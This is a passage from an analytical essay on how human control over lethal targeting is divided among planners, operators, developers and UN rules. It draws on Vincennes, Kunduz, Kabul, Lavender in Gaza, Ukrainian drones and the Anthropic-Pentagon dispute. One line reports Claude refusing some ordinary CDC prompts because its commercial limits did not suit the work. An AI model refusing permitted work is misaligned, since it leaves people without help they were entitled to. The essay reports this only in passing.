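A Navy medical team, asked to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes, described this as "scenario fulfilment". The crew's expectation of an attack had come partly from the earlier layers of control. Intelligence staff had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The task force had also directed ships to treat every track from Iran as an "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that General George Crist, the regional commander, ordered his staff to correct. The planners had thus made the crew more likely to see an attacker, whereas defenders of distributed control hope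 that planners will catch what an operator misses under pressure.

The task force commander's agreement added little as a check, because he had no usable live data link and knew only what the Vincennes told him. A second warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft with its own radar. One of its crew thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. Their assessment was independent of the Vincennes, but it played no part in the decision to fire.

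The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought the captain would have treated an unidentified aircraft much like an F-14, and that the false altitude probably did not decide the matter. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Fogarty's conclusion is a problem for the view that people are there to correct the machine, but it doesn't justify letting the machine decide, because the ship's Aegis combat system could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and under the "assumed enemy" directive an automatic version might have attacked as well.

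The Kabul strike happened on 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan and feared another suicide bombing at the airport. They watched Zemari Ahmadi from the air for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021), and wrongly concluded that he was a threat. The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict recorded the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children, the youngest aged two.

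Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led an inquiry into the Kabul drone strike that included interviews with 29 people. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the result an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". His full report is classified, so outsiders cannot establish whose mistake came first or which later check should have caught it.

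This pattern is most serious for the replacement version of distributed control, which relies on the earlier checks alone. In the layered-check formula, these cases have a high β, the share of misses with a common cause. But an operator working from the same video and briefing also shares the mistaken belief. The Vincennes had people at every console, and most of the later reports confirmed the first mistake.

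### Would more time or authority have helped?

The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting the gunboats. The crew over Kunduz had more than an hour, and the team in Kabul had most of a day. These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time, but they suggest that more time alone is not enough to prevent mistaken attacks.

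An extra minute might well have helped the Vincennes, because the correct altitude was already on several screens. The crew over Kunduz had time to check the no-strike list but did not. They spent much of the hour asking the controller for clarification, and he could not see the building either. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the Kabul launch showed a child in the compound. Nobody noticed at the time, though two minutes would have been enough to hold the missile. Said later found the child in the same data, but he already knew that children had died, and he had weeks to look, as he pointed out in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

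Lack of authority explains even less of what happened. The captain had held fire at 20 miles and could have done so again, and the aircraft commander over Kunduz could have refused consent. The Kunduz crew raised some of their doubts. They asked which rule of engagement allowed the attack and accepted the answer that it was self-defence, although they had seen nobody at the hospital do anything hostile. They lacked a rule telling them what to do when the coordinates and the description pointed to different buildings. Planners could have written that rule in advance, but a live crew would still have had to notice the conflict and apply it, which again favours the additive version.

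### Who took the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish predicts that blame in such cases will fall on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and the technological system is protected.

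Official punishment in these four cases mostly doesn't fit that prediction. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American naval personnel, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted one officer, Lieutenant Commander Lustig, for not verifying what he told the captain. Crist's review had included one administrative censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn in a memo released with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Defense Science Board's public recommendations on Patriot covered equipment, procedures and training, and proposed no action against any individual.

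After Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 service members (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). One was a general, so the blame reached senior ranks. None faced a court martial (Eckel, 2016, *USA*). After Kabul, Said found no crime and left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

Elish's idea better describes how officials explained the failures. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and attributed its difficulties near the coast to geography, while Crist attributed the false altitude largely to one man's fatigue and stress. Crist particularly criticized the adviser for relying on "one or two second class petty officers". Crowe did find some fault with the technology, and recommended redesigning the displays because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Inquiries that stop at the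 proximate cause tend to focus on the people most directly involved in the attack. In the Kunduz case, the American commander in Afghanistan rejected most of his investigator's general findings as unrelated to the strike's proximate cause.

The greater danger these records show for distributed control is that nobody is held responsible for much. Said's official conclusion about Kabul describes the problem of many hands. All four cases had identifiable operators, but that did not solve the problem.

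### The mistakes that somebody caught

Investigations are seriously biased as evidence on either model because officials open them when a strike kills the wrong people, but usually not when a lawyer rejects a bad target or a crew checks the no-strike list and returns without striking. The day before the airliner was shot down, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 and did not have to fire. Crowe's review covers that episode in one sentence.

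Accident reports can establish how a check fails but not which check is more reliable, because investigators examine only the strikes that went wrong. Suppose that 1,000 wrong targets enter a targeting process. Planners reject 990 of them, and operators stop five of the remaining ten. Investigators will find that both the planners and the operators failed in all five bad strikes, although the planners caught 99 per cent of the errors and the operators caught half of those that reached them. If the planners had caught half and the operators 99 per cent, the five investigations would look much the same.

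The American military also investigated itself in these cases. Eckel reported that it rejected calls for an independent inquiry into Kunduz. Said considered the Kabul strike unique and repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account nevertheless raised profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme.

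The Defense Science Board's summary, unusually, compares the failures with the number of sorties and successful interceptions. One of the Kunduz recommendations would have produced similar figures for air strikes by having headquarters review every strike on a building, not just the disastrous ones. These reviews would still have missed the attacks that somebody called off. To count those, an armed force would have to record each refusal, who made it and what they had noticed.

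## What reporting from current wars shows

Armed forces seldom publish records of that kind, especially during a war. Outsiders learn about AI in current attacks mainly from official statements, soldiers who talk to journalists, and the companies that supply the software. Official statements are fairly good evidence of what the rules require, but much weaker evidence that people follow them. Anonymous soldiers can describe practice more freely, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. A manufacturer knows its product best but has an interest in how the public sees it. Most of the named witnesses in the cases below appear in court papers, where an opponent could challenge them.

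The evidence from Gaza and Iran concerns AI decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve. Only the evidence from Ukraine concerns weapons that may strike without approval.

### Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, gives the fullest account of machine-generated target lists. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their claims, the Lavender software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

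The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check why the software had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes the passage in which one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man. This well-known figure is one anonymous person's account of their own routine. If it is accurate, the check could catch a mistake only when Lavender had picked a woman, and not when it had picked a man who shared a militant's name.

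Other software reportedly affected where and when the army struck. According to The Conversation, Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the military when people on Lavender's list went home. A former intelligence officer called Habsora "a mass assassination factory".

The IDF, the Israeli military, rejected much of this in a written reply to The Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people the military could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the use of Lavender, according to UPI (2024).

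The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The military mostly described its directives and the officers mostly described their work, and an officer who takes 20 seconds can still comply with a duty to verify if nobody specifies what verification involves. The military gave no figure in its reply for how long analysts take. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts contradict each other on whether anyone had to look beyond the software's output, and only the military's own records could resolve that.

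Whether an army has time to review such a long list depends on what counts as a review. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, fifty officers working eight hours a day would need about 15 days. If each name took a full day, the same officers would need 740 working days, or about three years. An army could therefore spend much more than 20 seconds on each name, though probably not the months of analysis that NATO's doctrine allows for an important target.

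The process the officers described formally satisfies the single-operator model, because someone approved each target. It also looks like distributed control, because intelligence staff, commanders and aircrews all took part. If the officers are right, neither arrangement ensured that anyone examined the evidence against a particular person.

### Ukraine

The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it over a video link, which the enemy tries to jam as the drone approaches. One way around jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) cites press reports from 2023 and 2024 that the Ukrainian army uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. It adds that operators usually do approve attacks by such munitions.

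This description covers two different designs. In one, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and if the link fails, software keeps that vehicle in view and steers towards it. In the other, a drone that loses its link looks for anything that matches its target profile. Only the second is an autonomous weapon in the sense used at the UN and by the Pentagon, because in the first a person has already selected the target. One article Bode cites, by David Hambling in Forbes, has a title about drones that "seek and attack" Russian forces without human oversight, which suggests the second design.

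The first design differs less from older weapons than it sounds. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from the target arrives 18 seconds later, and the operator cannot recall it in that time. An ordinary bomb dropped from 6,000 metres cannot be recalled either, and it falls for about 35 seconds. The main new risk is that the tracking software might switch to another object, such as a civilian car that passes in front of the marked vehicle, and the operator would no longer see this happen.

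When a drone searches for its own target, no person has judged that target shortly before the attack. The attack depends entirely on earlier decisions by the people who tested the recognition software, chose the permitted target types and set the area. If Ukrainian units use drones this way, the replacement version of distributed control is already in use, and they may have adopted it because of jamming rather than any argument about responsibility.

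The evidence for how often weapons attack on their own is weak. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) consider weapons completely beyond human control largely a conceptual possibility, and point out that it is often unclear what systems described as autonomous can do. A press report that a drone can attack on its own, especially a report that relies on the manufacturer's claims, does not establish that soldiers routinely use it that way.

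### Iran and the Gulf

The American military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and has said that humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This official statement concerns decision support and, if true, rules out an attack in which software made the last decision. But the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza also made a final call, so the assurance is little evidence of the quality of the decision.

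In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This does not establish what Claude did in the fighting with Iran, or whether it had any part in choosing targets.

| Case and source | Who set the criteria | Who approved | Time taken | What that person could see |
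|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, anonymous officers | Lavender's scores, and commanders who let staff rely on them | Intelligence officers | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Enough to check the target's sex, with no duty to see the raw intelligence |
| Gaza, official reply | International law and military directives | Analysts verified targets and commanders judged the harm | No figure given | Several intelligence sources |
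| Ukraine, drone that follows a marked target, press reports | The operator | The operator, before the link failed | Varies with the attack | Live video until the link failed |
| Ukraine, drone that searches alone, press reports | Whoever set the target profile and area | Nobody at the moment of attack | None | Nothing after the link failed |
| Iran, official statement | Left open | Humans made the final call | Left open | Left open |

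### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Fortune, citing the +972 investigation, reports a claim that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, which is the closest figure to an error rate in any of these cases. If it means that nine in ten listed people were militants, then 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. If officers had removed half of the wrong names and kept all the right ones, about 5 per cent of the remaining list would still have been wrong.

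Even a reliable error rate for the list would not be an error rate for attacks, because the military may never have attacked many of the people listed, and later checks may have removed some of the wrong names. A strike on a correctly identified militant can also kill neighbours, so the total number of civilian deaths does not measure how often the software was wrong. That total includes both people killed through mistaken identity and people whose deaths commanders expected and accepted.

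Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show how many there were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

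To compare AI-assisted targeting with older methods, investigators would need the number of attacks under each, the number that hit the wrong target, and the number of bad proposals that people rejected. They would also need to compare similar targets, since a commander may use software for junior militants and assign senior ones to experienced analysts. Without these figures, the reporting can raise serious doubts about how carefully people checked the software's proposals, but it cannot establish whether the software made more or fewer mistakes than human analysts would have. An armed force implies that it made fewer when it presents its tools as an aid to precision.

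### Distributed agency

A target list can influence people who never use the software that produced it. Bode calls this "distributed agency", where agency means the capacity to make choices and act. She locates it in the interaction between people and machines rather than in either alone. An analyst with a ranked list of suspects still makes decisions, but the software has already determined which names come first and which never appear.

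Bode places such human-machine interactions on a spectrum, according to how much room they leave for human or machine decisions. Software that only gathers and displays data may leave people a lot of room, while software that nominates targets leaves less, and Bode suggests that armed forces should worry more about the second kind. Automation bias, too much data and the desire to act at machine speed all shift decisions from people to machines. These effects can add up in a large operation, because each person may use several systems and one system's output may be another's input.

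Spreading tasks therefore does not ensure that people control the result. Suppose one program scores a man's phone records, a second puts him on a list because of the score, and a third estimates how many people are at his house. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each make a careful decision based on these outputs. If the first score is wrong, all three may approve an attack on the wrong man without neglecting any of their tasks.

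Ekelhof views distribution more favourably, although she too warned that software could limit what people later in the chain decide. Bode cites Ekelhof's later work with Persi Paoli as an example of looking beyond the operator. They disagree largely about what to presume. Ekelhof started from an organisation whose staff produced most of the information themselves, while Bode is concerned with organisations in which software increasingly produces it. Ekelhof's account fits the F-16 mission better than Bode's, which fits what the anonymous officers said about Gaza.

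Bode recommends that armed forces map their practices along the spectrum, but offers no way to measure where a practice belongs. Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure could help only in cases with one operator and one machine. Talk of machine agency could also obscure human decisions. JFJFP's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argues against losing sight of those decisions, and according to the officers themselves, people in the army decided that staff could adopt Lavender's lists without further checks.

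Bode stresses that a machine's design reflects choices by the people who programmed it and labelled its data. Some of what looks like the machine's influence is therefore its developers' influence.

### Can a developer hold a share of control?

A private developer may want to restrict how an armed force uses its product. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company demanded assurances on both points and that the government rejected any restrictions. Anthropic formally refused the new term on 26 February 2026. In early March Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, designated the company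 a supply-chain risk, which excluded its products from Pentagon systems.

The lawsuits that followed produced much better evidence about the developer's role than war reporting usually does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what Anthropic could and could not do. Much of the technical detail comes from a declaration by the company's head of public sector, so it is a manufacturer's account, but the government did not dispute most of it.

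Anthropic had three possible means of control:

- **Contract terms.** The company could prohibit a use, but it had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see either.
- **Training.** Anthropic determined how each new version behaved before handing it over. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then tested that version before approving it. Once deployed, a model did not change, and Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.
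- **Approval during operations.** Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, stated that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission, in real time, if it wanted an exception to the two prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

Training gave Anthropic the most influence. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose limits did not suit its work. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the agency. A telephone call to Anthropic would have been a poor safeguard in combat, because the person answering might know how Claude tends to fail but would know very little about the target and have almost no time to learn.

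On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which the court read as covering covert acts, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

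A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a different, broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". The judges said they did not dispute the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

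The appeals court thus accepted that the influence life-cycle frameworks count as a form of control is a security risk. It can be both, because anyone able to prevent a mistaken attack can probably also prevent one that the government lawfully wants to carry out. This applies to a military lawyer as much as to a company, but the lawyer belongs to the armed forces and answers to the state. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Hegseth had put it more strongly, accusing Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

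That accusation exaggerates the power the company held. Anthropic's two prohibitions were known in advance, and the company could not enforce them during an operation. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In these respects the prohibitions resembled a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for a certain use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The complaint about unelected executives has more force against the prohibition on surveillance, which rested partly on political values.

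A developer can therefore hold a substantial share of control before delivery, when it trains the model, tests it and decides what to sell. Its share afterwards is small, because a company that cannot see how its customer uses the model will not know if the customer breaks the agreement. Even before delivery, how much control it gains by refusing a sale depends on whether competitors would sell instead. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

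On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take up the case.

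The majority ruled on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, so a developer can presumably still tell the Pentagon where its model fails without risking the same treatment. For the weapon that confuses tractors with launchers, disclosing that flaw would be more useful than a general prohibition the company cannot enforce, as long as an officer with the authority to refuse the mission has to read the disclosure.

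## What states have written into rules and UN texts

Only a state's rules can create the post of an officer who must read a developer's disclosure and may refuse a mission because of it, so national policies and UN texts help to show which model of control governments will accept. These texts are weaker evidence of what soldiers do, and diplomats sometimes agree on a phrase because each can read it differently. Still, it is fairly clear that American and British policy and the UN drafts all spread control across a weapon's life cycle, and that none of them requires a person to approve each attack.

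### National policies and the 2019 principle

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons comes from the 2012 version. The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment does not mean manual control of the weapon. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander who sets good limits before launching it may well comply.

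The directive is more specific about the earlier stages. A panel of three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and another panel must approve it before fielding. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators must have training and a display that lets them follow what the weapon is doing.

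The Pentagon exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. In effect, it lets a live operator replace one of the earlier layers, the reverse of what the replacement version of distributed control proposes. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. The senior review may therefore be one of the first layers dropped in a war, even if it seems reliable in peacetime.

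British policy is more explicit about when people can exercise control. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The second option matches the interpretive version almost word for word. Britain defended the same view at the UN on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech-recognition software. The British delegate warned that focusing "too narrowly" on responsibility at one point in the life cycle would leave out an important category of control.

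In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. This is distributed control in outline, and every party agreed to it. But "interaction" is a much weaker word than "control", because a programmer who labels images for a weapon has interacted with it even if nobody controls what it later hits.

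### The draft of December 2025

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), parties to the convention have met every year since 2014 to discuss these weapons. They adopt the Group's reports by consensus, so any party can block a sentence it dislikes. The drafts are therefore a reasonable guide to what no government would veto, but not necessarily to what most governments want.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) keeps the familiar definition of an autonomous weapon and adds that a weapon still counts as one if an operator has set the parameters of the target. The extra rules therefore apply to the weapons for which planners would have to provide most of the control. The important question for each rule is whether people could satisfy it entirely before launch.

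| Clause in the draft | Who could satisfy it | Would action before launch be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Commander and legal staff | Apparently, because the assessment concerns the effects of the weapon's functions and not a particular target |
| Effects that those responsible can anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, time, area and number of engagements | Planners and commander | Yes, if the limits are tight enough |
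| No significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention | Engineers who lock the settings, or a person with a working link | Yes, if the settings are locked |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | An operator, or engineers who fit a timer | Yes, with a timer |
| A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | Planners and commander | Yes |
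| Legal review, testing, training, and measures against bias and automation bias | Lawyers, testers and instructors | Yes |
| Internal investigation of incidents | The state's own investigators | No, since it comes afterwards |

The limit on engagements comes closest to the single-operator model. Norway's delegate described it as a cap on what a weapon may do before "some kind of reauthorization", which resembles the human order between attacks that Roff and Moyes wanted. The draft contains no number, however, and the effect of any number would depend on whether it applied to each munition or to the whole mission. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so under a cap of one attack per munition, fifteen of them could still make fifteen attacks on a single authorisation. Only a cap for the whole mission would require a person to authorise further attacks, and that person might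 still approve the next one without seeing what it would hit.

A separate clause would have states ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle". This can mean control at every stage, including the attack, which supports the additive version, or enough control in total across all the stages, which supports the interpretive version. The words introducing the list, "as applicable throughout the entire life cycle", make the second reading easier because a state can decide that control during the attack was not applicable.

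The draft prohibits outright the use of a weapon whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A weapon with no operator can pass this test, because the test concerns the outcome. Most of the measures in the table are worded with "should" instead. The life-cycle list also begins "in addition to their legal obligations", which puts its measures outside the law. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be deleted because it wanted the testing, training and review measures to become legal rules in a binding instrument.

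A clause that requires human approval may still let the wrong person give it. In discussing a later draft of the clause on mission parameters, Belgium pointed out that a weapon could propose a change of mission and somebody at the manufacturer could approve it. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. The telephone calls that the Pentagon says Anthropic expected would have raised a similar problem.

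### "Control and human judgment"

Delegates spent much of the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, arguing about the word order of one phrase. The July draft had "human judgment and control", and the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing it to "control and human judgment".

Israel supported the change because the older phrase suggests continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. It preferred wording that would also cover design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. The United States had objected to the whole concept in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It maintained that humanitarian law does not require human control and that states mean different things by the term. It wanted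 the Group to describe in detail existing legal duties and the measures that help people carry them out.

Others worried that a text referring to "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Pakistan's delegate said that people limit the area and duration and set the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". Later in the same session, Finland's delegate used language similar to what the critics feared, saying that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort an attack.

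The Chair's order prevailed. Belgium had pointed out that even the older phrase was a retreat from "meaningful human control", the standard that Belgium and many other states had started with. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

This may overstate the loss. If the next sentence specifies that humans exercise the control, as it did in the Chair's proposal of 1 September, then a geographical limit in the software counts as human control because a person set it. Greece accepted the new word order on that basis. "Control and human judgment" is arguably the more accurate description of distributed control, which includes technical limits as well as people. The phrase is also easier to abuse, because a state can list many technical controls and say little about who understood them.

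### Until when people must be able to act

A harder dispute concerned the next sentence of the Chair's proposal, which said that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Norway read this as suggesting that a decision before activation is always enough. Its delegate said that such a decision is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change.

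Pakistan raised a more fundamental problem with the wording. The condition is met once somebody has made the determination, even if nobody can restrain the weapon afterwards. The determination could then replace control instead of being the reason for exercising it. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can be diligent and still have no ability to act.

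Ireland proposed that people must stay able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air defence engagement lasting seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway, whose own wording was similar, answered that it did not want constant control. Under Norway's wording, people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. If the law requires no new judgement, as may be true of a rocket interceptor with seconds to act, the wording requires nothing more.

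Israel wanted to weaken the Chair's sentence further. It objected that the sentence might require a human determination for each specific use, and proposed requiring only that the use comply with the law. Under that wording, a state could defend a weapon by its results alone. This is the most minimal form of the replacement version. It does not require a person to have thought about the particular mission, a requirement that most defenders of distributed control want to keep.

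Sri Lanka's delegate, by contrast, called the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole that would let machines attack without active real-time supervision and reduce human control to programming before the mission. Ecuador said that a prior human evaluation could not be enough by itself, while Nigeria and Bangladesh warned against involvement that was merely nominal or procedural. In March, Stop Killer Robots had argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. These positions all reflect the fear that states will use life-cycle language to excuse the absence of control when the weapon strikes.

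The fear is reasonable, but it has led few governments to support the single-operator model. Of the 27 states that spoke in that session, only Sri Lanka called for continuous oversight, and its delegate then conceded that real operations might need some flexibility. Ireland and Norway pressed hardest for control after launch, but both said in their own proposals that they were not calling for constant direct control.

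Although the United States opposed a treaty, it told the Group that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It complained that one clause was too weak because it required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, not that they do so when the law demands it. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, "to the extent feasible".

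A state's obligations depend on whether feasibility is judged only during the attack or also when the weapon is designed. If it is judged only during the attack, a state can buy a weapon with no abort link and then say truthfully that nobody could have cancelled the strike. If it is judged at the design stage, the state has to explain why it left the link out. Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity points to judging feasibility at the design stage, while the American wording leaves the timing open.

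The ICRC's position is a form of distributed control with compulsory layers, though it is easy to mistake for the single-operator model. Its delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The ICRC holds that people must instead control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It would do this by banning the systems that are hardest to control and applying all the listed measures to the rest. Australia, Canada and Israel, by contrast, treated the measures as options for states to choose from according to the circumstances.

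### A definition that may cover whole networks

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's article on EJIL:Talk!, quotes the new definition, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening.

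Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. It may be now, because the two operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an object, a program elsewhere may classify it, and any of several launchers may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. The Chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this, and notes that equipment that is not itself a weapon might become subject to legal review merely because it can contribute to an attack.

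The broader definition could help distributed control considerably. In many of the failures that worry its critics, a program far from the weapon produces a wrong label and everyone afterwards relies on it. If that program counts as part of the weapon system, lawyers and testers have a reason to examine it. But the broader definition also makes it harder to decide what to test. Ten sensors, five classification programs and four types of launcher can form 200 different chains. Showing an error rate below one in a hundred takes 299 trials without a mistake for each chain, so testing them all would take almost 60,000 trials. Engineers could run far fewer trials by testing the parts separately, but they would miss faults that appear only when particular parts work together.

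The Chair also recorded the Group's understanding of an exclusion from the definition, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon is excluded if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. It is still covered if they have approved only a category of target and left the weapon to find the members. This resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between a salvo fired at one column of tanks and a missile searching a defined area. On this reading, the definition excludes a Ukrainian drone that follows the vehicle its operator marked but covers one that looks for anything matching a profile.

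During the drafting, a delegation objected to adding words about "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. According to another United Nations transcript, it considered the essential question to be who determines the target, not precisely when. This view makes a good case for treating planners as the people in control. The argument works for a bridge, but less well for a formation of vehicles, which civilians may join after planners select it as a target.

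### What the negotiators took out

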